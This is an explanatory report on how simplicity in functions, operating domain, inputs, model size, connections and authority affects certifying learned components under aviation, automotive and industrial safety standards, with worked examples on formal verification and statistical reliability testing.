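# How system simplicity affects the cost and feasibility of certifying safety-critical AI

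## What certification is and the different ways a system can be simple

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets the safety rules for its intended use. Airliners, driverless cars and radiotherapy machines can kill people when they go wrong, so their makers must produce evidence of how they behave, including when a part fails or conditions worsen. Many makers now want to use neural networks in these products. A neural network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Regulators have long experience with written instructions but very little with training. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components with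 confidence. Keeping the AI simple might make certification cheaper, or possible where it was not, but this depends a good deal on what "simple" means, and engineers use the word for at least six different things.

The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) points to Part 21 of the federal regulations, which governs the certification of aircraft types, and Part 25, which contains the airworthiness standards for transport-category aeroplanes. The FAA's European counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025), EU law makes certification the main way to verify compliance, and compliance means working through documents from EASA and from standards bodies such as EUROCAE and SAE International. Medical devices fall under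 other authorities, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States. European carmakers need approval before sale, while American carmakers declare for themselves that their cars meet federal standards.

Certification is easily confused with verification, validation and assurance. Verification is showing, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that those requirements were the right ones. A brake controller can pass every test of its specification and still fail validation because the specification omits wet runways. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean tuning a model on data held back from training.) Assurance is all the planned work and evidence that justifies confidence in a system's safety. The developer does the assurance, and the authority decides whether it is enough.

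*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a newer scheme, the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with the FAA and NASA to let applicants use new kinds of evidence. An applicant has to show intent (the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need), correctness (the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions) and innocuity (anything in the product beyond the specification causes no unacceptable harm). Intent is close to validation and correctness to verification. Much of the case for simplicity depends on innocuity, because an applicant has less to show harmless when the product contains little beyond what its task requires.

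### One requirement, from hazard to safety case

One example of a safety requirement is that an aircraft's wheel brakes must not engage without a command. SAE published a worked example about the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner, and *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, redoes that example with mathematical tools.

The work starts from the hazard. If all the wheels brake by themselves during the take-off run, the harm depends on the aircraft's speed. The crew can still stop on the runway below a speed called V1, but above it they have to take off, and an aircraft that can neither gain speed nor stop in the distance left will probably crash. SAE's example therefore requires uncommanded braking of all wheels after V1 to be "extremely improbable", while braking with locked wheels before V1 need only be "extremely remote",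 which is a less strict requirement.

Aviation grades failures as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without safety effect. The grade sets an assurance level, from A for catastrophic down to E, which determines how much evidence the developer must provide. Each grade also has a target probability. For catastrophic failures on large aircraft, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. In addition, no single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

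Engineers then divide the requirement among the parts. One part is the meter valve, which lets hydraulic pressure through to a brake. It must satisfy a single logical statement, that pressure leaves the valve if and only if a command has arrived and there is pressure coming in. The "only if" half applies the ban on braking without a command to this valve. In the model that Bozzano and colleagues built, one line implements the valve by passing on the incoming pressure if there is a command and zero otherwise. A reviewer can compare that line with the statement and see that it complies. A model checker, a program that proves a statement for every state a model can reach, can confirm this and also that the parts' statements together imply the requirement on the whole system.

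Because a valve that obeys its commands can still break, the team added 33 kinds of failure, such as valves stuck open and sensors sending wrong signals. They then used software to search for the smallest combinations of faults that lead to uncommanded braking of all wheels. In the final design, no single fault was enough, but one pair was, as were two sets of four and 8,729 sets of five. The computed probability was 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but this is only a lower bound because the complete run timed out, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. The model also left out the flight phase, so the analysis could not distinguish braking before V1 from braking after it. The analysis did reveal a real flaw in an earlier design, where a pressure accumulator sat downstream of the valve that chooses between the two hydraulic circuits, and a fault in the accumulator could apply the brakes. SAE's document reports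 that problem only for a later design.

All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Aviation developers usually call the nearest equivalent a system safety assessment. Here the top claim would be that the brakes do not engage without a command after V1. The requirements for each part would support that claim, and proofs, fault lists and test records would support the requirements. The authority reviews the argument and either accepts it or returns it to the developer for more work.

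### What changes with a learned component

Valentin and colleagues trained a network for a camera system that finds the runway. The network receives a picture taken on approach, typically from several kilometres out, and returns the positions of four points, such as the runway's corners. A landing system can compute the aircraft's position from those points and the known geometry of the runway. An error of more than two pixels may shift that position by hundreds of metres.

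The requirement is easy to write (find the corners to within so many pixels), and testing is easy to begin, but there is no way to trace the requirement to the parts of the network that implement it. No single weight corresponds to a requirement the way the valve's one line did. A reviewer cannot inspect the weights and remove those that serve no purpose, or identify those that will cause odd behaviour in fog. In practice, as Valentin and colleagues observe, assurance often consists only of scoring the network on pictures held back from training. A network can score well by learning the geometry of runways or by relying on haze and colour grading, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the score alone.

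Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) ran into the same gap in a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their hypothetical runway camera system keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. At the lowest level, where a programmer would normally specify the code, they instead required the training data to include all known variations, except deliberate attacks, that can affect the output. They left open whether such a requirement is good enough. For innocuity, they fell back on listing the ways the network could contribute to harm and requiring a remedy for each, but they conceded that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

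Even a small network can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on. Luettig and colleagues trained one to recognise the colour of an LED plugged into an aircraft computer from the voltages measured at a series of currents. It has a single hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output their input if positive and zero otherwise) and fits in a one-megabyte memory partition. It made no mistakes on the LEDs in its training and validation data, but it was wrong every time on motors and empty sockets, mostly with full confidence. Driving another device as if it were an LED is a fire hazard that the team rates catastrophic. The wrong answers were predictable from the network's design, because it could answer only with LED colours, but its confidence was harder to predict, and the team learned of it by testing. A second small network, trained to flag unfamiliar readings, caught the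 motors but missed an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved much like a blue one.

### Six things "simple" can mean

Someone who recommends simple AI may have any of these in mind:

| What there is less of | A simpler runway camera | A less simple one |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Finds the runway's corners | Also reads taxiway signs and looks for other aircraft |
| Operating domain | One runway, in clear daylight | Any runway, at any hour, in rain and fog |
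| Inputs | One grey picture of 128 pixels | Several full-size colour pictures plus radar |
| Model size | A few thousand parameters | Tens of millions |
| Connections between parts | One camera, one network, one receiver | Three of each camera and network, with a computer comparing them |
| Authority to act | Shows the pilot a suggestion | Steers the aircraft, with nobody to override it |

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather or patients, in which people may use the system. A system can be simple in one row and complex in another.

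A model's size and the breadth of its task can vary independently. The network that Valentin and colleagues trained has one narrow task, but they built it on DINOv2-S, a general-purpose vision model with roughly 21 million parameters. The part they added to turn its output into four points has about 1,500. The camera network in the study by Paul and colleagues is tiny, but it is at level A because its outputs steer the aircraft and wrong steering is catastrophic. It takes a picture of 8 by 16 pixels, has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, and outputs the distance from the centre line and the heading. If the first 128 units are simply the pixels, it has about 2,300 parameters. It remains at level A even in the version where a human can override the autopilot, so reducing the system's authority to that extent did not lower the level. Luettig and colleagues intend their LED recogniser for both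 emergency lighting and cabin lighting, which are at levels A and D respectively because the consequences of failure differ.

Simplifying a network's inputs adds work elsewhere in the system. The runway-alignment network's developers wanted to analyse it with a proof tool, so they cropped each picture, shrank it to 128 by 256 pixels, divided it into 128 boxes and kept one brightness value per box. This made the network small, but the added processing step has to run identically in development, qualification and flight, and Paul and colleagues had to assume that somebody would verify it separately.

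The operating domain can be narrowed without changing the model. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) says the key to approval is demonstrating reliability quantitatively over the entire operating domain, so the amount of work depends on the domain. Paul and colleagues report one network's squared error on simulated pictures from four conditions: 2.7 under overcast skies, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. Excluding night from the operating domain lowers the worst figure from 15.7 to 3.7 with the same network, but the system must then be prevented from operating at night. Their design has a filter for abnormal inputs, but they list how to define "abnormal" for complex inputs as an unsolved problem. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, likewise considers defining the domain and tracing it down to the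 network a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework. Training on a narrow domain also doesn't always improve performance within it. A network trained only on night pictures had an error of 21.6 at night, which was worse than the network trained on all the conditions.

Connections between components are the most difficult case, because safety sometimes requires more of them. Connections can spread errors, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that an error in finding the runway could compromise the entire landing guidance. However, a single network cannot detect its own error on an image unlike any in its training data. Paul and colleagues therefore used three cameras and three networks, and required the flight computer to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. Simplicity also had mixed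 effects in the wheel brake designs that Bozzano and colleagues analysed. The simplest design, with 100 components against 169 in the final one, was the most likely to lose braking but the least likely to brake a single wheel without a command.

### Which simplicity, and which cost

Certification cost also has several parts. The developer pays to produce evidence, and the authority spends staff time reviewing it. Both may have to repeat this work after a change, which matters more for learned components than for most software because engineers may retrain a model whenever new data arrives. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* treats retraining as a separate certification problem. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a reviewer may not be able to point to what changed, as they can with edited lines of ordinary code.

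Feasibility is separate from all three. A developer with unlimited money still cannot certify a system if no accepted method yields the evidence its level requires, or if the authority has no rules for that kind of system. Aviation currently faces both obstacles. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and that in September 2026 the agency still had to respond to public comments. EASA added advanced automation to its concept paper, an earlier stage than a proposed rule, only in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the first international standard for developing and certifying aviation products with AI as still under development. The developer of a runway camera that advises a pilot can therefore work from draft rules, but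 the developer of one that lands the aircraft alone does not yet have even those, whatever the size of its network. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects manufacturers to seek certification first for narrowly defined applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. That forecast is plausible, but "narrowly defined" could refer to at least three rows of the table.

The effect of simplicity therefore has to be assessed separately for each row. The first question is whether reducing one of the six, while holding the others fixed, lowers the cost of the developer's evidence, the authority's review, or recertification after a change. The second is whether reducing it has ever made it possible to certify a system that could not be certified before.

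## The evidence that rules and standards require

Aviation has the most developed rules for safety-critical software. The evidence they require a developer to provide depends mainly on the assurance level, and simplicity matters mostly because it leaves less material to check. The central standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which EUROCAE calls ED-12C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the FAA and EASA accept it as the means of compliance for software on aircraft.

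### Tracing, coverage and unneeded code

DO-178C sets objectives, which are things a developer has to show, for example that the code complies with the detailed requirements. The assurance level determines how many of them apply:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
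| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

These numbers are the same for a program of 500 lines as for one of 500,000. A simpler program must still meet every objective for its level, but each objective takes less work because most of them apply to every requirement or every piece of code. Lowering the level from A to C removes only nine objectives, while lowering it from C to D removes another 36, since the developer no longer has to produce most of the evidence about the detailed design and the code.

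Much of the developer's work is tracing each system requirement to software requirements, then to more detailed requirements, source code and tests. The developer must also be able to follow the links back up. An extra function in a brake controller, such as a self-test on the ground, needs its own requirements, code, tests and reviews, and raises the question of whether it could interfere with braking.

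Structural coverage analysis then looks for code that the requirements do not account for. The developer writes tests from the requirements alone, runs them and measures which parts of the code ran. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the pilot has pressed the pedal and the wheels are turning. One test with both conditions true runs the statement that applies the brakes, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the brakes stay off. At level A the developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the pedal pressed and one with only the wheels turning. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, so complicated decisions cost more to test.

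If some code never ran, the developer has to find out why. Often a test or a requirement is missing, and adding it solves the problem. Otherwise the code may be dead or deactivated, which DO-178C treats differently. Dead code is a mistake that traces to no requirement and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft. The developer must remove it and assess whether removing it requires repeating earlier verification. The same applies to other code that traces to no requirement, even if it can run. Deactivated code is deliberate and traces to a requirement, but it is not supposed to run on this particular aircraft. It might be an unused library function or an option the airline did not buy. The developer may keep it, but has to show by analysis and test that nothing can switch it on by accident. If the code runs in another approved configuration, the developer has to test it there as well.

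A disabled function therefore continues to cost money until the developer removes it completely, which gives developers an incentive to leave out what the task does not need. Some tools strip some unused code automatically.

### Hardware that counts as simple

DO-254, RTCA's standard for electronic hardware, goes further by formally defining a category for simple items. A hardware item is simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions, without anomalous behaviour. All other items are classed as complex. The developer of a simple item still has to verify it and control its versions, but does not need extensive documentation of the design process. A simple chip in a level A brake controller remains at level A, but the kind of evidence changes, because a developer who can check everything the chip does has less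 need to prove that its designers worked carefully.

Very few devices are this simple. A logic chip with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible inputs, and a test bench can try all of them. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. If the chip has memory, the order of the inputs matters too. In AMC 20-152A, its guidance on DO-254, EASA tells applicants to consider how many functions and interfaces a device has, how simple these are, and whether its blocks work independently. Under DO-254, an item made entirely of simple items can itself be complex.

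DO-178C has no such category for software. But if a program is simple and isolated and its inputs are bounded, the developer can propose exhaustive input testing in place of some other verification activities.

Whether a developer can test a neural network exhaustively depends on the number of possible input combinations and hardly at all on the number of parameters. The runway-alignment network that Paul and colleagues studied has only a couple of thousand parameters, but it takes 128 brightness values. If each can have 256 levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures, so its developer would have to rely on mathematical analysis. A network with three inputs of 100 possible values each has only a million input combinations, and a developer could test them all even if the network had a billion parameters.

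### Simple aircraft under rules for complex ones

ARP4754A, a set of SAE guidelines, covers whole systems rather than their software and chips. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises it as an acceptable method for establishing a development assurance process. The case for such a process is that tests and analyses cannot fully cover a complex system, so the developer has to work in a way that makes design errors unlikely.

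*Small Airplane Considerations for the Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft* (Voros, 2013) argues that SAE's guidelines may needlessly burden developers of simple systems because they make no allowance for such systems. SAE wrote the guidelines in the context of Part 25, the rules for large aeroplanes, some of which have full fly-by-wire controls, but the FAA also associated the guidelines with Part 23, the rules for smaller aeroplanes. Most aeroplanes from the ten years before the paper had simple, easily understood systems, and many of them came under Part 23.

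Voros worked for Cessna, which makes small aeroplanes and would benefit from lighter requirements, but the description of the guidelines seems fair. *Planning for the Application of ARP4754A for New and Modified Aircraft Projects* (2015) likewise finds that ARP4754A and its companion AIR6110, the source of the wheel brake example, mainly describe an all-new, complex and highly integrated aircraft. The guidelines are only one way to comply, so the maker of a simple system can propose another, although persuading the authority to accept it also takes time. SAE's revised version, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), still includes Part 25 in its stated context. A developer can evidently get little benefit from building a simple system if the rules do not specify what a simple system is excused from.

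### What EASA requires of a learned component

EASA does not relax its requirements for neural networks when the aircraft is a small aeroplane. In April 2022, after applicants had proposed using such networks, it issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* as a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a feature that the existing rules do not cover. The condition requires applicants under the small-aeroplane rules to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning. EASA gave novelty as the reason, since the existing rules did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. It also lists the absence of "unintended function" as hard to guarantee.

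Structural coverage helps to find unintended functions in ordinary software, but it cannot do so in a neural network. The program that runs a network is typically a short loop of multiplications and additions, and every input goes through all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. If the network has learned something its task does not need, no unexecuted code will reveal it.

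EASA's answer is learning assurance, planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes the diagram a W.

The developer begins with the operating domain, meaning the distances, angles, light and weather in which the camera has to find the runway. EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in this domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into boxes and check each for enough data and stable behaviour. If the developer splits each condition into ten ranges, four conditions produce 10,000 boxes and six produce a million. This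 growth is probably the strongest reason in EASA's framework to narrow what a system does. The agency leaves the choice of method to the developer, though, and Werner notes that there is no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods would satisfy the objectives.

Next, the developer sets requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data, checks the pictures against those requirements, and keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing. The records must allow an auditor to trace how the developer produced any version of the model, from the raw pictures to the final weights.

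The developer chooses performance measures for training and records the software and hardware used. If the developer wants credit for the training process, by arguing that it reliably produces a safe model, the training tools must be qualified. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, fixed model.

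The developer then verifies the model on independent data. EASA also wants a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do on new pictures than on those used to train it. A smaller model can help because classical bounds loosen as a model's capacity grows. The model must also be stable under small disturbances and in rare conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, since no finite set of tests covers a large input space, and that researchers have therefore turned to formal verification.

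The last kind of evidence covers integration. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much weaker one in the aircraft, often with less precise arithmetic. They have to document each conversion and show that it did not degrade the model. If they later change the aircraft's computer, they must analyse which evidence they need to redo. A network small enough to run without compression avoids some of this work.

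None of these steps limits the number of parameters. A model's complexity still matters for explainability, because EASA recognises that it limits how well people can understand what a network does. Where full insight is impossible, the agency expects additional safety measures, so a model that engineers can understand may need fewer. In the second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are already leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit logic instead of learning from data.

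### AI levels

Alongside the assurance levels, EASA grades AI systems by the role they leave to people, using four levels described in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A system that uses a runway camera would be at Level 1 if it showed the pilot a suggestion, Level 2 if it steered under the pilot's supervision, and Level 3 if it landed the aircraft with nobody watching.

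These levels measure the system's authority to act, regardless of the network's size. The AI level and the criticality together determine which of the concept paper's objectives apply, so a developer can reduce the evidence required by giving the system less authority. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because a lower AI level does not necessarily lower the assurance level, as with the runway-alignment network and its human override.

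### What regulators admit so far, and why

The documents now in preparation differ in what they let through:

| Document or authority | Techniques | Role of the AI | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Mainly supervised learning, finished before service | Levels 1 and 2 | No learned components at level A or B at first |
| EASA's proposed rules (November 2025) | Supervised and unsupervised learning, finished before service | Levels 1 and 2 | No systems that could fail catastrophically |
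| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning, finished before service | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, air traffic systems | Up to level C |
| FAA | Models that stay fixed in service | Case by case | Low criticality first |

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers, and the model looks for patterns in the data.

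EASA's proposed rules are not yet in force. Ryan reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace adds that EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, 120magl's summary for drone operators, lists catastrophic failures among the exclusions, along with high-impact hybrid systems and AI verification tools that no human checks independently. If that summary is right, the rules could admit systems whose failure would be hazardous (level B), which would go further than the industry standard that EASA hopes to use alongside them.

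That standard is ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE and SAE are writing together. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper is broader than any of these, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) released it in June as draft guidance and took comments until 12 August.

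The restriction on criticality depends little on how simple a system is. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's initial refusal of levels A and B to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques, and SAE and EUROCAE describe their ceiling as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". The draft standard would therefore exclude the tiny runway-alignment network because it is at level A, but would cover a level C network with millions of parameters if its developer used supervised learning and stopped training it before it entered service. EASA also does not give a learned component a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

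Complexity does influence the choice of techniques. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA regards unsupervised and reinforcement learning as more complex than supervised learning, and less well understood. That judgement concerns the training method, though, and reinforcement learning can produce a very small network. The ban on learning in service has a different purpose. If a model keeps changing, the evidence that the authority approved no longer describes it. The limit to Levels 1 and 2 restricts the system's authority to act, and limited authority is one meaning of "simple", but EASA presents the limit as a matter of which levels it addresses first and is already working on Level 3.

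The FAA comes closest to openly favouring simplicity. It has no general rules for learned components and deals with them case by case, starting with narrow, low-criticality applications. An early case is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network and gave the FAA a description of the design, the operating domain, the training data and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in a formal issue paper.

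Collins and the FAA picked the function because it was at level D. It was at that level because it only advises a pilot, who makes the decision. At level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to the code, the two checks that do not work on neural networks. The network's small size did not reduce the requirements. The case shows that a narrow advisory function can meet the standard, but it is much weaker evidence that a small network could do so at a higher level.

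The FAA is also concerned that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency has told industry that it expects evidence on the model's precision and expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This is close to the reasoning behind DO-254's simple items, and it could favour simple networks more than a process standard would, since a network with few inputs is easier to examine thoroughly. If the FAA and EASA end up with different requirements, developers may have to certify the same product twice. Simplifying the network would not prevent this duplication, and Bezzecchi and colleagues think the added cost would probably rule out machine learning on aircraft altogether.

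### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. They derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data throughout its life, and write an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit on criticality comparable to the level C ceiling in the draft aviation standard. For ordinary software, ISO 26262 highly recommends low code complexity and restricted component size at every integrity level.

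IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety equipment, can allow a maker to claim a higher safety integrity level (SIL) for simpler hardware. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Hardware is type A if engineers know all the ways each component can fail and can fully determine how the item behaves when one does. All other hardware is type B. If an item has no backup and between 60% and 90% of its failures are either safe or detected, the standard's usual route allows its maker to claim up to SIL 2 for type A but only SIL 1 for type B. Microprocessors normally count as type B because of their own complexity, so even a network with ten parameters gets no benefit from the hardware rule if it runs on one. For software, the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, however simple the AI is.

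## Mathematical results on proof, testing and range of behaviour

A developer who wants to show that a system never gives a dangerous answer can try every possible input, prove the property mathematically, or run the system for a long time and count the failures. Removing one input variable or a few units from a network can reduce the work of exhaustive testing and proof by a factor of a thousand. Counting failures takes as long for a simple system as for a complicated one, unless simplicity gives the developer another reason for confidence or lowers the reliability the system needs.

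### Trying every input

A sensor that reports a 10-bit number has 1,024 possible readings. Three such sensors have about 1.1 billion combinations, which a test bench running a million tests a second can check in 18 minutes. Four sensors take 13 days, and five take 36 years. Each added sensor multiplies the time by 1,024, so a developer with a thousand test benches can test only one more sensor in about the same time. Using 8-bit readings instead cuts the time for five sensors from 36 years to 13 days. If the system's answer depends on the previous set of readings as well as the current one, testing three sensors takes as long as testing six, about 37,000 years.

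The developer also has to know the right answer to every test. At a million tests a second, another program has to supply the answers, and that program can have mistakes too.

Engineers in other fields avoid testing most cases by testing the extremes. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, it will hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this reasoning doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. ReLU networks avoid part of this problem because their output is continuous and is linear over whole regions of the input space, so a proof can cover an entire region at once.

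### Proving a property for every input

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If it is fixed in advance which ReLUs in a network are active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its inputs. Checking whether that function can exceed a safety limit is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But *n* ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, so the network can have up to 2ⁿ linear pieces, which is 1,024 for 10 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A straightforward solver may have to check every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happens in practice as well as in theory, and that it limits such solvers to very small networks.

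Even so, proof can take far less computation than exhaustive testing. The runway-alignment network that Paul and colleagues studied has about 10³⁰⁸ possible input images. If its 32 hidden units are all ReLUs, the network has at most 4.3 billion linear pieces, and a computer checking a thousand pieces a second would finish within 50 days.

The actual number of pieces is often well below 2ⁿ. In a small example from Katz and colleagues, a network with one input and two ReLUs outputs its input, which it can do by computing max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*). Two ReLUs allow four combinations of active and inactive, but here the first is active only for positive *x* and the second only for negative *x*, so only two pieces occur, and together they form a single straight line.

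The number of inputs also affects how many regions a network can divide its input space into. In a network with a single layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU splits the input space along a flat boundary. These 300 boundaries create at most about 20 billion regions with five inputs, but the limit is above 10⁸⁸ with 128 inputs. Narrowing the operating domain can also make verification easier, because some ReLUs may then be always active or always inactive. For example, a ReLU that computes max(0, *x* − 3) is always inactive if *x* stays below 3, so the solver can drop it.

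No known verification method is fast for every network, and Katz and colleagues argue that this is because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a correct "yes" answer can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here, a "yes" means that some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, which an engineer can check by running the network on that input.

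For the harder half of the argument, they turn a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the solver has to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not *c*" as 1 − *c*, and each clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

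where the *q*s are the clause's three terms. This equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, and for a puzzle with 50 clauses the verifier has to decide whether the output can reach 50. It can do so only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. For example, a network's inputs can be fractions, so the original proof added ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but these also allowed 0.5. The paper also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so a shallow network is not necessarily easy to verify. However, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

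NP-completeness describes the worst case. Cutting a network from 40 ReLUs to 30 lowers the maximum number of pieces from 1.1 trillion to 1.1 billion, but the actual proof may speed up by much less. It could even slow down if the smaller network uses its remaining ReLUs in a more complicated way. Good solvers also examine far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that *Reluplex* delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore or discard many ReLUs, and they proved several properties of networks with 300. A developer can find out how long a proof will take for a particular network only by measuring it.

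A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. "Pressure leaves the valve only if a command has arrived" is precise, but nobody can write down which of 10³⁰⁸ pictures show an aircraft two metres left of the centre line. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. In a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

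### Counting failure-free hours

Statistical testing requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). If that chance is below 5% for some value of λ, and the system runs for *n* hours without failing, the developer can reject that value with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3. A developer who observes no failures in *n* hours can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per hour.

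To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average, a developer needs three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 34 years. A single failure raises the required total to 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then repairs or retrains the system, the earlier hours were spent testing a different version.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. Their target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, was ten times stricter. A system that just met it would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years to produce one. Fixing bugs as they appear does not make the testing practical. Extrapolating from one program's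 failure data, they estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

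None of these calculations contains a term for the size of the system:

| System | Trying every input, at a million a second | Ceiling on linear pieces (2ⁿ) | Failure-free hours to show 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 10-bit inputs, 40 ReLUs | 36 years | 1.1 trillion | 3 billion |
| Four 10-bit inputs, 40 ReLUs | 13 days | 1.1 trillion | 3 billion |
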